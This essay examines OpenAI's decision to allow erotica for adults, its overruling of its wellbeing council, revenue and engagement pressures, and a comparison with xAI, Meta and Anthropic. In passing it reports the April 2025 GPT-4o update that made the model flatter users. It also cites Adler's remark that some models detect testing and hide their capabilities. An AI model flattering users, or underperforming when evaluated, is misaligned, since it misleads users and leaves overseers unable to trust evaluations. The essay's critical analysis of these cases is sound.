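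The Charter's warning was about the late stages of building general intelligence, so a quicker product launch doesn't strictly contradict it. Adler's comparison is still fair as a comment on how the company responds to pressure. Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* concludes that voluntary promises can't withstand such pressure and that safety needs laws. A common legal standard would also weaken the case for substitution, because the rival would no longer be so much worse.

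### Paying for the mission

OpenAI does need money. It is buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is "relatively small", and Altman presents these purchases in *Our principles* as steps towards AI that everyone can afford. If the purchases are worthwhile, a subscription from an adult who wants erotica helps to pay for them.

The contribution would probably have been small. The earlier estimate of $192 million a year from adult mode is less than a fifth of the $1 billion that Disney decided not to invest after OpenAI closed Sora. A defender could answer that large companies grow through small gains, and that people who came for the erotica might have stayed for other things. But this answer depends on retaining users, which OpenAI says is not its goal.

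The argument also has no limit, since it would justify any product that sells. Altman accepted a limit when he cited the avatar in August. Two months later he announced erotica, and he suggested that erotic content would boost growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. He could hold both views if he believed that people would become attached to an avatar in a way they would not to text, but OpenAI's own council thought that this could happen with text too.

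Ji, an observer quoted by Fortune (2025), saw a tension between the story companies tell investors and politicians about general intelligence and how they act in the market, where OpenAI operates "somewhat like a social media company".

OpenAI's legal structure should keep some of this tension out of its decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI accepted when it restructured that the new corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. It isn't clear whether launching adult mode would count as such a decision, but there is a good case that it would, because the council's objections concerned suicide and children.

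If revenue counts as serving the mission, a director could get around the rule by saying that he had thought only of the mission, which needs funds. The rule protects users only if directors first decide whether a product is safe enough, without counting the money it would bring in for good causes. It would also have limited how much weight directors could give to investors' doubts in March 2026, even though those doubts favoured caution.

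### Small risks and large ones

An explicit story can't help anyone build a weapon, and OpenAI addresses explicit content and weapons in different documents. Its Preparedness Framework covers severe risks from the most capable models, while its Model Spec covers how models should behave day to day.

But OpenAI's safety aims extend beyond catastrophes. Altman's principles also cover local harms and "corrosive societal effects". In the August 2025 post, OpenAI said it held itself to one test, whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That test covers a relative who turns to an erotic chatbot after a divorce. Allowing erotica can therefore conflict with OpenAI's stated aims even if it doesn't affect catastrophic risk.

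Adler thinks it bears on that too, because it shows how the company manages risk. He worked on the 2021 ban on erotica, which followed trouble with a text adventure game. One analysis classed over 30% of its players' conversations as explicitly lewd, according to Deepfake Watch. Adler writes that he and his colleagues didn't object to erotica as such, but worried about some users' intense attachment to chatbots and had no tools to manage that safely.

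In October 2025 Adler wanted proof that the tools now existed. OpenAI had just published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but without earlier figures for comparison. The company also reported a fall in unsatisfactory replies, but that figure compares models and doesn't show whether fewer people were in trouble than before. Adler proposed regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of harm.

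Adler cites OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, although researchers had known of the problem for years and he estimates that a test costs less than $10 in computing power. He argues that a company should show it can manage harms it can see and measure before anyone trusts it with those it can't, such as a model that deceives its makers. He notes that some models already detect when they are being tested and hide what they can do.

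A company could reasonably be relaxed about erotica and strict about biological weapons, because different teams handle them and a mistake with erotica is far easier to reverse. Deciding how much risk an adult may take is also partly a judgement about values, and eight specialists in health and technology have no final authority on that, so overruling them is partly a judgement about values too. OpenAI's treatment of the council is therefore some evidence of how it would act on a larger matter, but it is unclear how much.

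Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless about catastrophic risks. She expects 30% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones to override a unanimous council on a matter like erotica. When she learns that the company did so, her confidence that it is careful falls from 50% to 33%. If she expects 60% of the careful companies that do this and 40% of the careless ones to back down later, learning that the company shelved the plan raises her confidence to 43%. Such an episode should slightly lower a sensible observer's confidence in the company, and a second one like it should lower it further.

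She should give more weight to cases where the same people or methods are responsible for both kinds of risk. At xAI, the team handling major dangers had two or three people for most of 2025, and Adler notes that the company delayed publishing its safety framework. The flattering version of GPT-4o came partly from rewarding replies that users liked. A model that learns to please people instead of helping them has learned the wrong goal, the kind of failure researchers fear in more capable systems. This concern applies to flattery and engagement, but not to a model that writes an explicit scene on request and then stops.

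### A test for telling principle from convenience

A company that loosens its rules out of respect for adults may publish the same announcement as one that does so for money, but it should behave differently afterwards. It would also loosen its rules on subjects that earn it nothing. It would publish what it knows about harm, since adults need that information to choose well, and let its advisers delay a launch. It would also keep engagement out of its training goals, because a free choice means little if the company has designed the product to sway it.

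| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosens where it doesn't pay | Yes, on politics and unpopular but legal requests | To some extent | Hard to tell from leaked rules | On refusals generally, not on erotica |
| Publishes harm data | Some, without comparison over time | Outsiders produced the main figures | On its social networks | Some, on use more than harm |
| Lets advisers delay a launch | Overrode them, then stopped | Went ahead despite warnings | Its chief ethicist approved the rules | Not tested on erotica |
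| Keeps engagement out of training goals | Promised, but failed in April 2025 | No, judging by Ani's instructions | Leaked rules don't settle it | Promised, but outsiders can't check |

OpenAI has the best record on respect for adults. It reduced refusals and moralising on many subjects that bring in no obvious revenue, though the changes of February 2025 may have earned it some political goodwill. Musk's record is more mixed than his critics allow. He kept X permissive while its advertising income fell, which suggests conviction as well as calculation. But xAI required a $30 subscription for its companions, and X first responded to the scandal over images that undressed women by limiting image creation to paying users.

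Meta's leaked guidelines allowed its AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and it's hard to see what the company would earn from that. But Meta had kept the rules private, so adults couldn't know what they were choosing, and the permission can hardly have been a gesture of respect towards them.

Anthropic has kept erotica out, but this is evidence of principle only if the company loses revenue by refusing. Like Microsoft, it probably loses little, since it sells heavily to businesses and programmers.

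None of the four has published enough about harm for an adult to compare their products. Deepfake Watch calls OpenAI's statistics "corporate theater" because they lack historical context. That is too harsh, since the estimates were unflattering and OpenAI could have withheld them. But the company has not yet published the error rates of its age prediction or the research it promised on erotic conversations. The best-known counts of Grok's sexualised images come from a charity, a newspaper and a research group. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that companionship and role-play together made up under 0.5% of conversations with Claude, but a low figure is expected from an assistant that refuses erotica, and it doesn't show how those users fared.

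Advisers have had more influence over details than over launches. According to OpenAI, members of its council helped decide which parental controls it built first and how it words alerts to parents about a teenager in distress. The council unanimously objected to adult mode, but OpenAI initially went ahead with it. X's safety teams had even less influence, as their repeated warnings about sexual images changed little until the public saw the results. The power to delay a launch does little when advisers don't object, and at Meta the chief ethicist was among those who approved the guidelines on chatbots and children.

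Adler is sceptical of voluntary commitments. He writes that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments to make them easier to meet, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have made major launches without first publishing the test results they had promised. This record is a reason to treat Anthropic's and OpenAI's written promises about engagement only as statements of intent.

OpenAI's promise covers what the company optimises replies for, but engagement can also shape a model without being part of the training reward. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of a model that differ by chance in how much they flatter people. If the company releases whichever version brings the most users back the next day, it will probably release one of the more flattering ones. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o partly because of its return rates. Turley's target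 of 5% more daily users, set that October, gave staff a reason to choose the same way again. Outsiders could check whether they do only if OpenAI published the measures it uses to choose between versions, along with the results for its most dependent users.
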